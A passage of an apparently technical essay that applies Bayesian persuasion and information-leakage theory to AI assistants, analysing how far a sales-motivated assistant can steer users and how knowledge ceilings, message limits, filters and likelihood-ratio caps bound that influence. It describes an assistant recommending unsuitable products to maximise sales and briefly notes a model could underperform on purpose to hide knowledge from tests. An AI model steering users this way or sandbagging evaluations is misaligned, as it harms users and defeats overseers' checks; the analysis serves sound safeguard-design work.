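Yachbes and Tardos then construct a rule that guarantees the AI a large share. The AI draws a second, fictitious set of answers from the prior and shows the user both sets without indicating which is real. The user considers each set equally likely to be real and guesses "yes" wherever either has a "yes", because ties are resolved in the AI's favor. A fact with prior probability p therefore gets a "yes" with probability 2p − p². The prior-over-threshold limit is 2p for p below 1/2 and 1 otherwise, and 2p − p² is always at least halfway from p to that limit. An optimal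 rule must give the AI at least as much in total as this rule does, and subtracting that amount from the largest possible sum leaves the user with at most (n + R₀)/2.

The cap on the user's benefit thus comes from a lower bound on how much the AI can steer the user. When the facts are independent, the AI can apply the sale-maximising rule to each one separately and reach the prior-over-threshold limit on all of them, so the user gains nothing.

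A similar result holds when the facts are nearly independent. If the prior gives every combination of facts at least 1 − η times the probability it would have under independence, the user's gain is at most ηn. Stronger correlation can help the user because the AI has to use one message for all the facts, which may limit how much it can mislead about each one.

Yachbes and Tardos show that such gains are possible by constructing a prior over six correlated facts. The user expects 3.1 correct guesses without the AI and 3.9 under a rule that is optimal for the AI, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. One message in this rule reveals that the first fact is false and leaves the other five at 50–50. The best universal constant is between 39/31 and 3/2, and they leave its exact value open.

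The example is rather generous to the user. The AI gets five "yes" guesses on average with the helpful rule, but it would also get five by saying nothing, because five of the six facts have a prior probability of exactly 0.5 and the user guesses "yes" when the odds are even. Yachbes and Tardos define the user's payoff as the best one available among the AI's optimal rules, so the 3.9 figure assumes that the AI, though indifferent between the helpful rule and silence, chooses the one that is better for the user.

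### What if the assistant can lie?

The user has so far known the assistant's rule, and the assistant has kept to it. Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, compare this with two other versions of the example with a 0.3 prior:

| What the sender can do | Chance of the favoured action |
|---|---|
| Commit to any rule | 60% |
| Commit, but only to rules that do not randomise | 30% |
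| Say anything, with no commitment | 0% |

Without commitment, the assistant cannot persuade the user at all. If the user bought after some message, the assistant would send that message for every product, so the message would carry no information. The user anticipates this and ignores the assistant.

Kamenica and Lin proved that, for almost all preferences over finitely many states and actions, commitment helps the sender exactly when the best committed rule involves randomising. But a ban on randomising would be hard to enforce. In their example, a school can get the same effect as randomising by giving different grades to students who differ only in irrelevant ways. An assistant could likewise use the colour of the box to choose which three-sevenths of unsuitable products to recommend.

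*Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) gives the general solution without commitment for senders who want the same action in every state. The sender's best payoff is the value at the user's prior of the *quasiconcave envelope* of v, which is the lowest function that is nowhere below v and never rises after falling. In the shopping example v never falls, so it equals its quasiconcave envelope, and the sender's best payoff at the user's prior is 0.

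A deployed language model falls between these cases. Its weights and instructions fix its answering rule before the user asks anything, which is more commitment than a human salesperson can offer. But users cannot read the rule from the weights, and the company can change the instructions quickly.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models partial commitment. The sender announces a rule, but the message follows it only with some probability, called the sender's credibility. Otherwise the sender picks whatever message it likes, and the receiver cannot tell which has happened. In the shopping example, the assistant can offset its occasional freedom to lie by announcing a more honest rule, which keeps sales at 60% as long as credibility is at least 4/7. At exactly 4/7, the announced rule is fully honest, and the assistant still recommends three-sevenths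 of unsuitable products because it lies whenever it is free to. Below 4/7, even a fully honest rule cannot offset the lies, and sales drop straight to 0.

With more than two actions, a loss of credibility can help the receiver. In the paper's main example, a government wants a firm to invest and commissions a report from the central bank. If the bank is fully credible, the firm's expected profit is 1/4, no better than without the report. If credibility falls to 2/3, the government has to commission a fully revealing report to be believed, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3.

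Another possibility is that the assistant cannot fabricate evidence but can choose what to look for and what to show. Arieli and Stewart study a sender who privately runs a number of tests, unknown to the receiver, and discloses only the results it likes. They prove that the sender can still do as well as with full commitment if it can always run at least one test and wants the same action in every state. (They also cover some other preferences.)

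In their product example, the sender repeats one test as often as it can and reports a favourable result if it gets one. The receiver allows for this, so each test has to be stricter than the sender's ideal single test. If the number of tests the sender can run follows a geometric distribution with a mean of two, each test passes 20% of bad products. With retries, one in three bad products pass at least one test, the same share that the committed sender would choose. Requiring every piece of evidence to be genuine would not lower the ceiling in this example.

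Selective disclosure can still hurt the sender in other models. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), the sender loses credibility because the receiver suspects undisclosed follow-up investigations.

Public records can also take the place of commitment. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) considers a receiver who can observe only how often the sender uses each message. A sender who wants a sale in either state gains nothing by rearranging its recommendations while keeping their frequency at 60%, so the sale-maximising rule passes this test. Recommending 60% of products at random also passes, though a user who kept buying would then lose 0.24 on average. Accuracy records are more useful, but they can also restore the assistant's power. According to *Persuasion for the long run*, publishing coarse summary statistics about past accuracy, as many websites do, can support the full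 persuasion outcome without reducing the sender's payoff.

### What if the user does not know the rule?

In all these variations the user understands the assistant's incentives, and the prior divided by the threshold remains an upper limit. The limit fails when the user is wrong about the assistant's rule, like the user who mistook constant recommendations for honest test results and always bought. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that persuasion that systematically harms receivers suggests they have limited rationality, because a Bayesian who knows the rule could always ignore the message. So if an assistant's influence harms users on average, the limit may not hold for them.

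A user who learns from experience regains some of the protection. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, study a receiver who does not know the rule and need not know the prior, but adjusts to the results of past choices. They assume that the receiver has low *swap regret*, meaning that in hindsight the receiver could not have gained much on average by replacing one action with another every time they took it after a given message. The sender's average payoff can then exceed the commitment optimum only by an amount proportional to the receiver's average swap regret, which shrinks towards zero over time. This holds even if the sender knows the receiver's learning algorithm and changes its own rule every round.

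Many learning methods satisfy only the weaker condition that the receiver could not have gained much by always taking the same action after a given message. Lin and Chen show that a sender facing such a receiver can sometimes do significantly better than the commitment optimum by changing its rule over time.

In the shopping example, the weaker condition is enough. A user who does at least as well as they would by never buying must at least break even on their purchases, so at most half of those purchases can be bad. Only 30% of products are suitable, so in the long run the user buys at most 60% of the time. This bound doesn't require the user to apply Bayes' rule, but it does require many similar purchases and a clear result from each. Someone who buys a car every ten years, or who never finds out whether a supplement worked, has little chance to learn this way.

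## Limiting what the assistant knows or how much it can say

An assistant that knows for certain whether the product suits the user can sell it 60% of the time, even to a user who understands its rule. A designer can try to lower that figure by giving the assistant poorer information or by restricting what reaches the user.

### A ceiling on knowledge

Suppose the ceiling experiment is one run of the 75% test, and the assistant has no other evidence about the product. A favourable result (probability 0.4) supports a belief of 0.5625, and an unfavourable result (probability 0.6) supports a belief of 0.125.

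The assistant sells most by recommending the product after every favourable result and after as many unfavourable ones as it can without losing the sale. Let m be the total probability of the unfavourable results that it passes off as favourable. After a recommendation, the user's belief is

(0.4 × 0.5625 + m × 0.125) / (0.4 + m),

which equals the buying threshold of 0.5 when m is 1/15. The assistant therefore misreports one in nine unfavourable results, and the user buys 0.4 + 1/15, or 46.7%, of the time.

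The concave envelope gives the same answer. No garbling of the test can move the user's belief outside the range from 0.125 to 0.5625, so we draw the envelope only over that range. It rises from 0 at a belief of 0.125 to 1 at 0.5, and its height at 0.3 is 0.175/0.375. An assistant that knows the truth does better because its negative answers lower the user's belief to 0, so it needs fewer of them to balance its recommendations.

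Since an assistant can always discard extra information, lowering the ceiling never increases the most it can achieve, whatever the user and the objective. But sales can fall slowly as the ceiling comes down. For the user with a prior of 0.3:

| Accuracy of the ceiling test | Sales if the assistant reports honestly | Highest possible sales |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 60% |
| 90% | 34% | 56% |
| 75% | 40% | 46.7% |
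| 70% | 42% | 42% |
| Below 70% | 0% | 0% |

A test that is 70% accurate doesn't help this user, since a favourable result only makes them indifferent between buying and not buying, yet it still lets the assistant make a sale 42% of the time. If the test is less than 70% accurate, nothing the assistant says can persuade them to buy.

The protection also varies a great deal between users. These users all buy at a probability of 0.5:

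| Prior | Highest possible sales, assistant knows the truth | Highest possible sales, 75% test as ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 46.7% |
| 0.45 | 90% | 82.5% |
| 0.499 | 99.8% | 99.6% |

The ceiling protects sceptical users completely and nearly undecided ones hardly at all. The worst case over all users is still 1.

### When the user gains from a less informed assistant

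Fewer sales do not make this user better off. At both 60% and 46.7%, half of the purchases are mistakes and the user's expected gain over silence is zero.

*Limiting Sender's Information in Bayesian Persuasion* (Ichihashi, 2019) shows that this holds more generally. In its model, a designer chooses the ceiling, the sender chooses any garbling of it, and the receiver picks one of two actions. If the sender prefers the same action in every state, the receiver gets the no-information payoff whatever the ceiling is. As with the sale-maximising rule, the sender recommends its preferred action more and more often, until the receiver no longer gains from following the recommendations.

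Forcing the assistant to pass on results unaltered would help this user more than any ceiling. *Experimental Persuasion* (Ball and Espin-Sanchez, 2021) compares a sender who can only choose among feasible experiments with one who can also garble the outcome. If the 75% test is the only feasible experiment, removing the option to garble lowers sales from 46.7% to 40% and gains the user 0.05.

Ichihashi also describes every outcome a designer can bring about by choosing a ceiling. In some, the user gets the same payoff as with no information, and the sender gets at least as much as from silence. In the others, the user gets more, but the sender must get at least as much as it would by imposing its favourite action without looking at the state. No advice that helps the user can meet this condition if the sender is a seller who wants a sale in every state, because the seller would do better by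 imposing a sale every time. The condition is easier to meet if the seller would rather avoid some sales.

One of Ichihashi's examples has three equally likely states, which we can read as three kinds of product:

| | Good | Mediocre | Defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's payoff from buying | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Shop's payoff from a sale | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the shop loses money on defective products because customers return them. An assistant that can identify all three kinds recommends the good and the mediocre ones, so the user breaks even and the shop averages 2/3. If the designer lets the assistant learn only whether the product is good, it can't tell mediocre products from defective ones. The two are equally likely, so selling a product that isn't good would earn the shop nothing on average, and the assistant has no reason to recommend it. The assistant then recommends only good products,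 which raises the user's payoff to 1/3, as much as full information would bring, and lowers the shop's to 1/3.

In another example, the product's value to the user is spread evenly between −3 and 2, and a sale is always worth 2 more to the seller than to the user. A fully informed seller recommends everything above −2, so the user's average payoff is 0. The best ceiling for the user reveals only whether the value is above −1. The user then gets 0.3, compared with 0.4 if they learned the exact value, and the seller's payoff falls only from 1.6 to 1.5.

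To find the best ceiling, Ichihashi swaps the roles, so that the user chooses the experiment and the seller decides whether the sale goes ahead. If the user does better in this game than in the original, the experiment they choose is the best ceiling. Otherwise, the designer should not limit what the assistant knows.

Restricting the assistant can also hurt the user. If the shopping assistant shared the user's aims, replacing its full knowledge with the 75% test would cut the user's gain from 0.30 to 0.05. If there are only two states and the unrestricted sender has a single best strategy, a ceiling never helps the user, however many actions there are. With three or more states and three or more actions, Ichihashi knew of no tractable general solution.

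So a designer who does not know what the assistant wants can still be sure that lowering the ceiling will not improve the best result the assistant can get by steering the user. But to choose a ceiling that benefits the user, the designer must know the assistant's objective quite well. If the seller in the last example had shared the user's aims, the "best" ceiling would have left the user 0.1 worse off.

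### Fewer messages

A designer might limit the form of the assistant's answers instead of what it knows, as the AISI agenda suggests. This does very little to limit the assistant's influence on a yes-or-no decision. The sale-maximising rule uses only two messages, so an assistant limited to one bit can still reach the full 60%.

In *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, Aybas and Turkel (2026) solve the general problem of a sender limited to k messages. They replace the concave envelope with a version that averages the sender's payoff over at most k posteriors. The limit has no effect once k reaches the number of states or the number of actions, whichever is smaller.

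With more options, it can matter. Suppose exactly one of five products suits the user, with prior probabilities of 0.3, 0.25, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. The user buys a product only if they are at least 80% sure it is the right one, and the assistant wants to sell something, no matter what. Aybas and Turkel's solution for games of this type gives:

| Number of messages | Highest chance of a sale |
|---|---|
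| 2 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 68.75% |
| 4 or more | 100% |

With two messages, the assistant can only recommend the likeliest product or nothing, and the limit is that product's prior probability divided by the threshold, 0.3/0.8. With three messages, it can also recommend the second-likeliest product, which raises the limit to 0.55/0.8. The four likeliest products have a combined probability of 0.9, so with four messages the assistant can always recommend one of them and leave the user 90% sure.

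Restricting the assistant to two or three messages doesn't help the user here, because every recommendation leaves them exactly 80% sure and therefore indifferent to buying. They start to gain only with four messages.

Aybas and Turkel also prove that, if the sender's worst outcome counts as zero, adding a message to k existing ones raises the sender's payoff by at most 2/(k − 1) of its current value. So removing one of a hundred permitted replies lowers the assistant's payoff by at most 2%.

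### A limited rate over many decisions

A designer could instead limit how much the assistant says across many decisions. *Mutual information* measures this as the average amount by which messages reduce the user's uncertainty. We measure uncertainty by *entropy*, which for a yes-or-no fact with probability p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). Entropy is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0 when the user is certain. The *capacity* of a communication channel is the most mutual information that one use of it can carry.

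In *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, Le Treust and Tomala (2017) study a sender facing many independent copies of the same decision. They prove that the sender's average payoff cannot exceed the best payoff from an experiment whose mutual information is at most the capacity available per decision. The sender can approach this limit by encoding many decisions together.

In their example, investors consider projects that are equally likely to be good or bad, and they approve a project only if they are at least 7/8 sure it is good. With no limit on messages, the firm gets 57.1% of projects approved. If it can send only one yes-or-no message for every two projects, it gets 28.6% approved by ignoring half of the projects and using one message for each of the others. Sending one message about each pair raises this to 33.3%, and the share approaches 51.9% as the firm reports on larger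 groups of projects together. Halving the number of messages therefore reduces approvals by less than a tenth if the groups are large enough.

Applying the same theorem to the shopping user with a prior of 0.3 gives:

| Bits per decision | Highest average chance of a sale |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 42% |
| 0.28 or more | 60% |

Telling the whole truth takes 0.88 bits per decision, about three times as much as the sale-maximising rule. A rate limit low enough to reduce steering is therefore already too low for the assistant to tell the whole truth.

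Noise in the channel has a similar weakness. In an earlier draft, *Persuasion with limited communication resources* (2017), Le Treust and Tomala consider a channel that flips each yes-or-no message a quarter of the time. For a single project, no message can make the investors more than 75% sure, so they never approve it. But when the firm can link many projects, using the channel once for each, the share approved approaches 29.8%.

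In the shopping example, sending one message through this channel limits sales to 45%, slightly less than the 46.7% from a ceiling test with the same error rate. But if the assistant can repeat itself, the user can average out the flips, and the limit rises back towards 60%. Errors in the assistant's evidence don't average out however long it talks, so adding noise to the evidence is much safer than adding it to the messages.

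### A filter that garbles the assistant's messages

*Mediated Persuasion* (Kosenko, 2020) places a mediator between the sender and the receiver. The sender chooses an experiment, and the mediator can garble its messages before the receiver sees them. This garbling never benefits the sender, who could have applied it without the mediator, but it might benefit the receiver.

This seems to conflict with Blackwell's theorem, by which a garbling never makes a message more useful. However, the theorem compares fixed experiments, and a filter can lead the assistant to choose a different one. Suppose the assistant knows whether the product suits the user and may only send "yes" or "no" to a piece of software, which then shows the user one of three labels at random:

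| Assistant's message | "Recommended" | "Possible" | "Not recommended" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| No | 0 | 3/14 | 11/14 |

If the assistant is honest, a "possible" product is exactly 50% likely to suit a user with a prior of 0.3, so the user buys it. The user also buys every "recommended" product, which brings total sales to 45%. If the assistant says "yes" to even a few unsuitable products, the user stops buying "possible" ones and sales cannot exceed 30%, so the assistant does best by telling the truth. The user then gains 0.15, which is half of what the whole truth would bring, but would gain nothing without the filter.

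The filter works only if its operator sticks to it. Once the assistant is honest, an operator who cares about the user would rather pass on its messages unchanged, and an assistant that expected this would return to the sale-maximising rule. As *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators* (2022) points out, Kosenko's mediator chooses a policy at the same time as the sender and so cannot be sure how the sender will generate its signal. Kosenko finds that the receiver benefits from a mediator who wants more information revealed than the sender does, but less than all of it, so a mediator with exactly the receiver's preferences is not ideal.

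Software can keep to a fixed rule more easily than a person, but the fractions in this filter suit one user. For a user with a prior of 0.25, a "possible" product is not worth buying even if the assistant is honest. The assistant then has no reason to be honest, and the user gains nothing.

### Enforcing a ceiling on a language model

A designer can enforce a ceiling fairly easily when the relevant fact, such as a new laboratory result or a rival's sealed bid, arises after training and can reach the assistant only through a component the designer controls. If the component passes on only a coarse or noisy version of the fact, the assistant's replies are garblings of that version, however capable the model is. The component must give the same noisy answer each time, or the assistant could recover the fact by asking repeatedly.

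Limiting what the assistant knows is harder when the question is whether a product suits a particular user. The assistant may have learned about the product in training, and it can infer things about the user from their wording or their answers to its questions. Adding one clue that is as accurate as the 75% test and independent of it raises the highest possible sales from 46.7% to 52.5%. Clues may also matter only in combination, as with the user's secret bit earlier. A user's wide feet and a shoe's narrow fit are an example. The ceiling therefore has to cover everything the assistant could work out by the end of the conversation.

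Developers can leave material out of the training data, or train a model not to use what it has learned. To certify a ceiling on the model's information, they would also need an upper limit on how well it could predict the state by any method. Tests provide only a lower limit. If the model predicts suitability correctly 75% of the time, it has at least that much information, but a different prompt might bring out more, and a model with a reason to hide its knowledge might do badly on purpose. No general method is known for certifying an upper limit for a model that has broad knowledge and can question its users freely.

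An assistant with limited knowledge could still look for more, and it can lose credibility if users suspect it of running investigations it doesn't disclose. Fudenberg and Pei (2026) show that this suspicion keeps a sender below its full commitment payoff in every equilibrium if the receiver is uncertain enough about how many extra experiments the sender can run, and if the sender can benefit from selective disclosure after running its ideal experiment. A company may therefore have a commercial reason to let outsiders verify which searches its assistant makes, but a search log would not show what the model inferred from the conversation.

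Limits on messages are much easier to enforce, because a simple program can reject any reply that is not on a fixed list. But when a person is deciding whether to buy one product, even limiting the assistant to two replies doesn't change the best result it can achieve.

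## Bounds that hold for every prior and every set of preferences

Restricting what the assistant knows protects sceptical users far more than undecided ones, and the designer rarely knows which kind is asking. Computer security researchers likewise cannot say in advance what an attacker already believes about a secret or will do with it, so they look for numbers that depend only on the system that leaks the secret. In their work, the secret corresponds to the state, the leaking system (a *channel*) to the experiment, and the attacker to the user.

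### Gain functions and the miracle theorem

Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, described an attacker's aims with a *gain function* g(a, x), the payoff for making guess a when the secret is x. A gain function therefore defines a decision problem whose actions are guesses. It can reward the attacker for guessing the whole secret, part of it, or something close to it.

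Write π(x) for the prior probability of state x, and P(m | x) for the probability of message m in that state. Without advice, the user's expected payoff is

max over a of [ sum over x of π(x) × g(a, x) ].

With advice, the user can choose a different action after each message, and the expected payoff is

sum over m of { max over a of [ sum over x of π(x) × P(m | x) × g(a, x) ] }.

The column maxima are the highest probabilities in each column of the experiment's table. For the 75% test, they add up to 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5. The base-2 logarithm of this sum is the experiment's *min-capacity*, which is 0.585 bits for this test. Alvim and colleagues proved a result they call the "miracle theorem", which says that an experiment can multiply a Bayesian user's expected payoff by at most the sum of the column maxima, whatever the user's prior, if payoffs are non-negative.

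To prove the theorem, we replace every P(m | x) in the second formula with the highest probability in column m. Because the payoffs are non-negative, this cannot lower any term. This maximum is the same in every state, so we can take it outside the inner sum, which leaves the expected payoff without advice. Each message therefore contributes at most its column maximum times that payoff, and adding these bounds over all messages gives the theorem.

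A user with a prior of 0.5 who earns 1 for a correct choice reaches the limit, because their expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) showed that some payoffs reach it for any prior that gives every state a positive probability. The payoff for identifying a state has to be inversely proportional to that state's prior probability. For example, a user with a prior of 0.3 could earn 1 for buying a suitable product and 3/7 for declining an unsuitable one. The test then raises their expected payoff from 0.3 to 0.45.

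*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) considers an attacker who wants to guess some function of the secret, possibly a randomised one. The designer doesn't know which function. The paper defines *maximal leakage* as the logarithm of the largest factor by which a message can raise the chance of a correct guess, over all such functions. Maximal leakage equals the min-capacity if the prior rules out no state. It stays the same if the attacker picks the function after seeing the message, or is allowed several guesses. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) extends the framework to attackers whose gain is a function of their probability of guessing correctly, and maximal leakage remains an upper limit for them.

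### Payoffs with no natural zero

The theorem limits a ratio, and ratios of payoffs can be misleading. We can rewrite the shopping user's original payoffs of 1, −1 and 0 in other ways without changing any decision:

| Payoffs | Without advice | With the 75% test | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.05 | undefined |
| Original plus 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 6 |
| Original plus 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
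| 1 for a correct choice, 0 for a mistake | 0.70 | 0.75 | 1.07 |

The factor of 6 doesn't contradict the theorem, because buying an unsuitable product still has a negative payoff in that row. But even the two rows with non-negative payoffs give different factors for the same user. The increase is 0.05 in every row.

Alvim and colleagues give a more dramatic example in their 2014 paper. A program stores 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users and reveals one of the passwords, chosen at random. This raises an attacker's chance of guessing the whole list from 2^−10,000 to 2^−9,990, and the chance of guessing any single user's password from 2^−10 to 1. Both chances grow by a factor of 1,024, but an attacker who wants the whole list has gained practically nothing.

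For these reasons they also developed an additive version. It covers every user for whom the payoff of any given action varies by at most 1 between states. For a given prior, the most that any of these users can gain from an experiment is exactly the average total variation distance between prior and posterior. For the user with a prior of 0.3 and the 75% test, this is 0.21, the average movement of belief. For users whose payoffs vary by more than 1, the bound is this distance times the largest variation in any action's payoff.

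To see why it is an upper limit, suppose the user's beliefs change by a total variation distance d, meaning that a total probability of d moves from some states to others. Each unit of probability moved changes an action's expected payoff by at most 1, so no action's expected payoff changes by more than d. The highest expected payoff therefore also changes by at most d, and averaging over messages gives the bound. Alvim and colleagues construct payoffs that attain it.

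With two states, the average movement is 2p(1 − p) times the distance between the rows of the table, where p is the prior. This movement is largest at p = 0.5, so the 75% test is worth at most 0.25 to anyone in this class. The 2014 paper also analyzes a cancer test that gives a positive result to 90% of people with cancer and 7% of people without it. That test is worth at most 0.0132 if one person in 125 has cancer, and at most 0.415 at any prior.

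With more than two states, finding the worst prior is harder. For one three-state channel, it assigns the states probabilities of roughly 0.44, 0.09 and 0.47. Even for an attacker who only wants to guess the secret, deciding whether the gain can reach a given level is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known for large tables.

Both versions limit the user's gain but not steering. The sale-maximising rule has a column sum of 1 + 4/7, or about 1.57, which is slightly higher than the honest test's, even though the rule is worth nothing to the user it was designed for.

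### Facts correlated with the state

A message about one fact can also give the user information about another. Alvim and colleagues cite an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, in which someone knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. That person can work out Turing's height from the average height of Lithuanian women.

Suppose the shopping user wants to know whether the product would suit a friend with similar tastes. The test result depends on the friend's tastes only through the user's own. For each action and each state of the original problem, we can average the payoff over what may be true of the friend in that state. These averages form an ordinary payoff table for the original problem. They are non-negative if the payoffs being averaged are, and they vary no more between states than those payoffs do.

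Both limits therefore apply without change, as Alvim and colleagues proved in 2014. The designer doesn't need to know which correlations the user has noticed or which ones someone might discover later. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) shows that the multiplicative limit cannot be improved here. For any prior, there are correlated facts for which the chance of a correct guess rises by a factor as close as we like to the sum of the column maxima, counting only messages that can occur.

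The argument fails if the assistant has separate information about the friend. The designer then has to include the friend's tastes in the state.

### A cap on every message

The sum of column maxima is an average over messages, so a rare but decisive message hardly affects it. The earlier test that reveals the truth 1% of the time has a column sum of only 1.01, yet it leaves one user in a hundred certain. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2022) compares two channels that both have a column sum of 2, for a secret with three equally likely values. In one, a message with an overall probability of 1/6 reveals the secret completely, while in the other, no message makes any value more than two-thirds likely.

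A *likelihood-ratio bound* is stricter. It requires that no message be more than e^ε times as likely in one state as in another. For the 75% test, e^ε is 3, so ε is ln 3, about 1.10.

The condition comes from *differential privacy*, a standard for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. In the original version, the bound applies to any two databases that differ in one person's record. That bound would be too weak for an assistant. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) describes an insurer that learns from a medical study that smoking causes lung disease and raises a smoker's premium. The study can change the insurer's beliefs a great deal and still satisfy differential privacy, because no single participant had much effect on the results.

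An assistant needs *local* differential privacy, which applies to every pair of states. *Beyond Epsilon* (Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google, Apple and Microsoft use it to collect data from people's devices.

As with the factor of 3 for the 75% test, no message can multiply or divide any user's odds between two states by more than e^ε. To find the largest possible change in a probability, write r for e^ε. A user with prior p can reach at most pr / (1 − p + pr). The difference between this and p is largest when p = 1 / (1 + √r), and the posterior is then √r / (1 + √r). The belief has moved by

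(√r − 1) / (√r + 1) = tanh(ε/4).

*Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) derives this limit and the worst-case prior for an attacker who wants to know whether a particular person is in a database. For the 75% test, the limit is 0.268, reached when a user's probability rises from 0.366 to 0.634.

Cohen and Fausti (2023), in *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures*, proved a result that extends this to any number of states. Each state has a ratio of posterior to prior probability. Let H be the logarithm of the largest ratio divided by the smallest. The total variation distance between the prior and the posterior is then at most tanh(H/4). By Bayes' rule, each state's ratio equals P(m | x) divided by the overall probability of the message, which is the same for every state and so cancels. H is therefore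 the logarithm of the largest entry in the message's column divided by the smallest, which is at most ε. One message can therefore change the probability of any event by at most tanh(ε/4).

| Experiment | Sum of column maxima | Min-capacity (bits) | Highest likelihood ratio | Limit on movement of belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Truth 1% of the time, otherwise blank | 1.01 | 0.014 | unlimited | 1 |
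| 75% test | 1.5 | 0.585 | 3 | 0.268 |
| Sale-maximising rule | 1.57 | 0.652 | unlimited | 1 |
| The whole truth | 2 | 1 | unlimited | 1 |

Gonze and colleagues note that e^ε is also an upper limit on the factor in the miracle theorem. But a small min-capacity does not imply a small ε. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) proves that capacities can approach zero while ε grows without limit.

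For a question with two possible answers, a bound on the likelihood ratio also limits how much the assistant can steer the user. If the ratio is capped at 3, the assistant's way of answering is a garbling of the 75% test, so even an assistant that knows the truth can sell to a user whose prior is 0.3 at most 46.7% of the time.

The cap restricts honest advice just as much. If a user is 90% sure that a product is safe, their odds are 9 to 1. Under a cap of 3, a warning can only bring those odds down to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%, even if the assistant has conclusive evidence that the product is dangerous.

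### The nearly indifferent user

No cap above 1, however low, guarantees that most people won't change what they do.

Suppose the cap is 1.01, so any message can be at most 1% more likely in one state than in the other. The assistant knows whether the product is suitable. It advises against 1% of unsuitable products and 1%/1.01, or about 0.99%, of suitable ones, and recommends the rest. A recommendation is then about 1.0001 times as likely for a suitable product as for an unsuitable one. That is just enough to persuade a user who buys if the probability that the product is suitable is at least 0.5, and whose prior is 0.49998. The advice therefore raises this user's chance of buying from zero to 99%.

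The same construction works for any cap above 1 and any probability below 1. The assistant sends its discouraging message with a small probability η for unsuitable products and η/e^ε for suitable ones, so recommendations have a likelihood ratio slightly above 1. If a user's prior is just far enough below their threshold that a recommendation brings them up to it, they buy with probability at least 1 − η, and η can be as small as we like.

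Capping the min-capacity doesn't help either, since it is only about 0.00014 bits in this example.

An assistant that isn't trying to steer anyone can have a similar effect. With two actions, the honest 75% test changes any given user's action less than 75% of the time. But suppose a user is choosing between two products, A and B, and thinks each is equally likely to be better. Picking the better one is worth 1, picking the worse one is worth −1, and putting off the decision is worth 0.001. Without advice, the user puts off the decision, because each product has an expected value of 0. A test that is right 50.1% of the time gives the favoured product an expected value of 0.002 after either result, so this user's action changes every time.

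More generally, if every message in an experiment is at least slightly more likely in one of the two states than in the other, some user with three options will change their action after every message. A cap that covers all users on how often actions change must therefore be 100% for any such experiment, however uninformative it is.

### What a change of action can cost the user

The users who are easiest to steer have the least at stake, and we can use this to bound any user's loss.

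Let a be the action the user would have taken without the message and b the one they take after it. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the decision problem, and d the total variation distance between prior and posterior. By the beliefs the user held before the message, switching from a to b loses

(payoff of a under the prior) − (payoff of b under the prior).

We can write this loss as the sum of three differences:

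- the payoff of a under the prior minus the payoff of a under the posterior, which is at most R × d;
- the payoff of a under the posterior minus the payoff of b under the posterior, which is at most 0 because the user chose b;
- the payoff of b under the posterior minus the payoff of b under the prior, which is at most R × d.

The first and third limits hold because moving a probability of d between states changes an action's expected payoff by at most R × d, the same step that Alvim and colleagues use for their additive bound. The total loss is therefore at most 2 × R × d.

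The sale-maximising rule attains this bound. It moves the user's belief from 0.3 to 0.5, so d is 0.2. Suppose a correct choice pays 1 and a mistake pays 0. Under the user's original beliefs, the expected payoff is 0.7 from not buying and 0.3 from buying. The loss from buying is therefore 0.4, which equals the bound of 2 × 1 × 0.2.

Under a likelihood-ratio bound, d is at most tanh(ε/4), so the loss is at most 2R × tanh(ε/4) for every prior and every decision problem with payoff range R. If the likelihood ratio is capped at 3, no message can persuade anyone to take an action that previously looked worse by more than 54% of the range. With a cap of 1.01, that limit falls to about 0.5% of the range, and the user who bought 99% of the time in the example loses 0.00004.

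This bound limits the expected loss, calculated from the user's earlier beliefs. A particular purchase can still turn out as badly as the payoffs allow, and if the earlier beliefs were badly wrong, they are a poor standard for judging the advice.

The bound also doesn't cover harm to people other than the user. Suppose two electricity suppliers suit a user almost equally well, but one pollutes a river. A very weak message can decide which supplier the user picks, and the user loses almost nothing either way. If we used the payoffs of the people living along the river in the proof, the second step would fail, because the user did not choose b for their benefit. The bound would cover them only if the user gave their interests full weight. An assistant that steers thousands of nearly indifferent customers towards the polluting supplier could therefore do a lot of damage while staying within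 every limit in this section.

### Adding up over a conversation

The likelihood ratio of a whole conversation is the product of the ratios of its messages, each calculated given what came before. If each message's ratio is at most e^ε, the ratio for a conversation of n messages is at most e^(nε).

| Messages, each with a cap of 3 | Cap on the change in odds | Limit on movement of belief |
|---|---|---|
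| 1 | 3 | 0.268 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 243 | 0.879 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.992 |

Ten favourable results from independent 75% tests reach the last row and would raise a user's belief that the product is suitable from 1% to 99.8%. An unsuitable product would get ten favourable results about once in a million attempts. If all ten replies come from a single test result, the cap is still 3.

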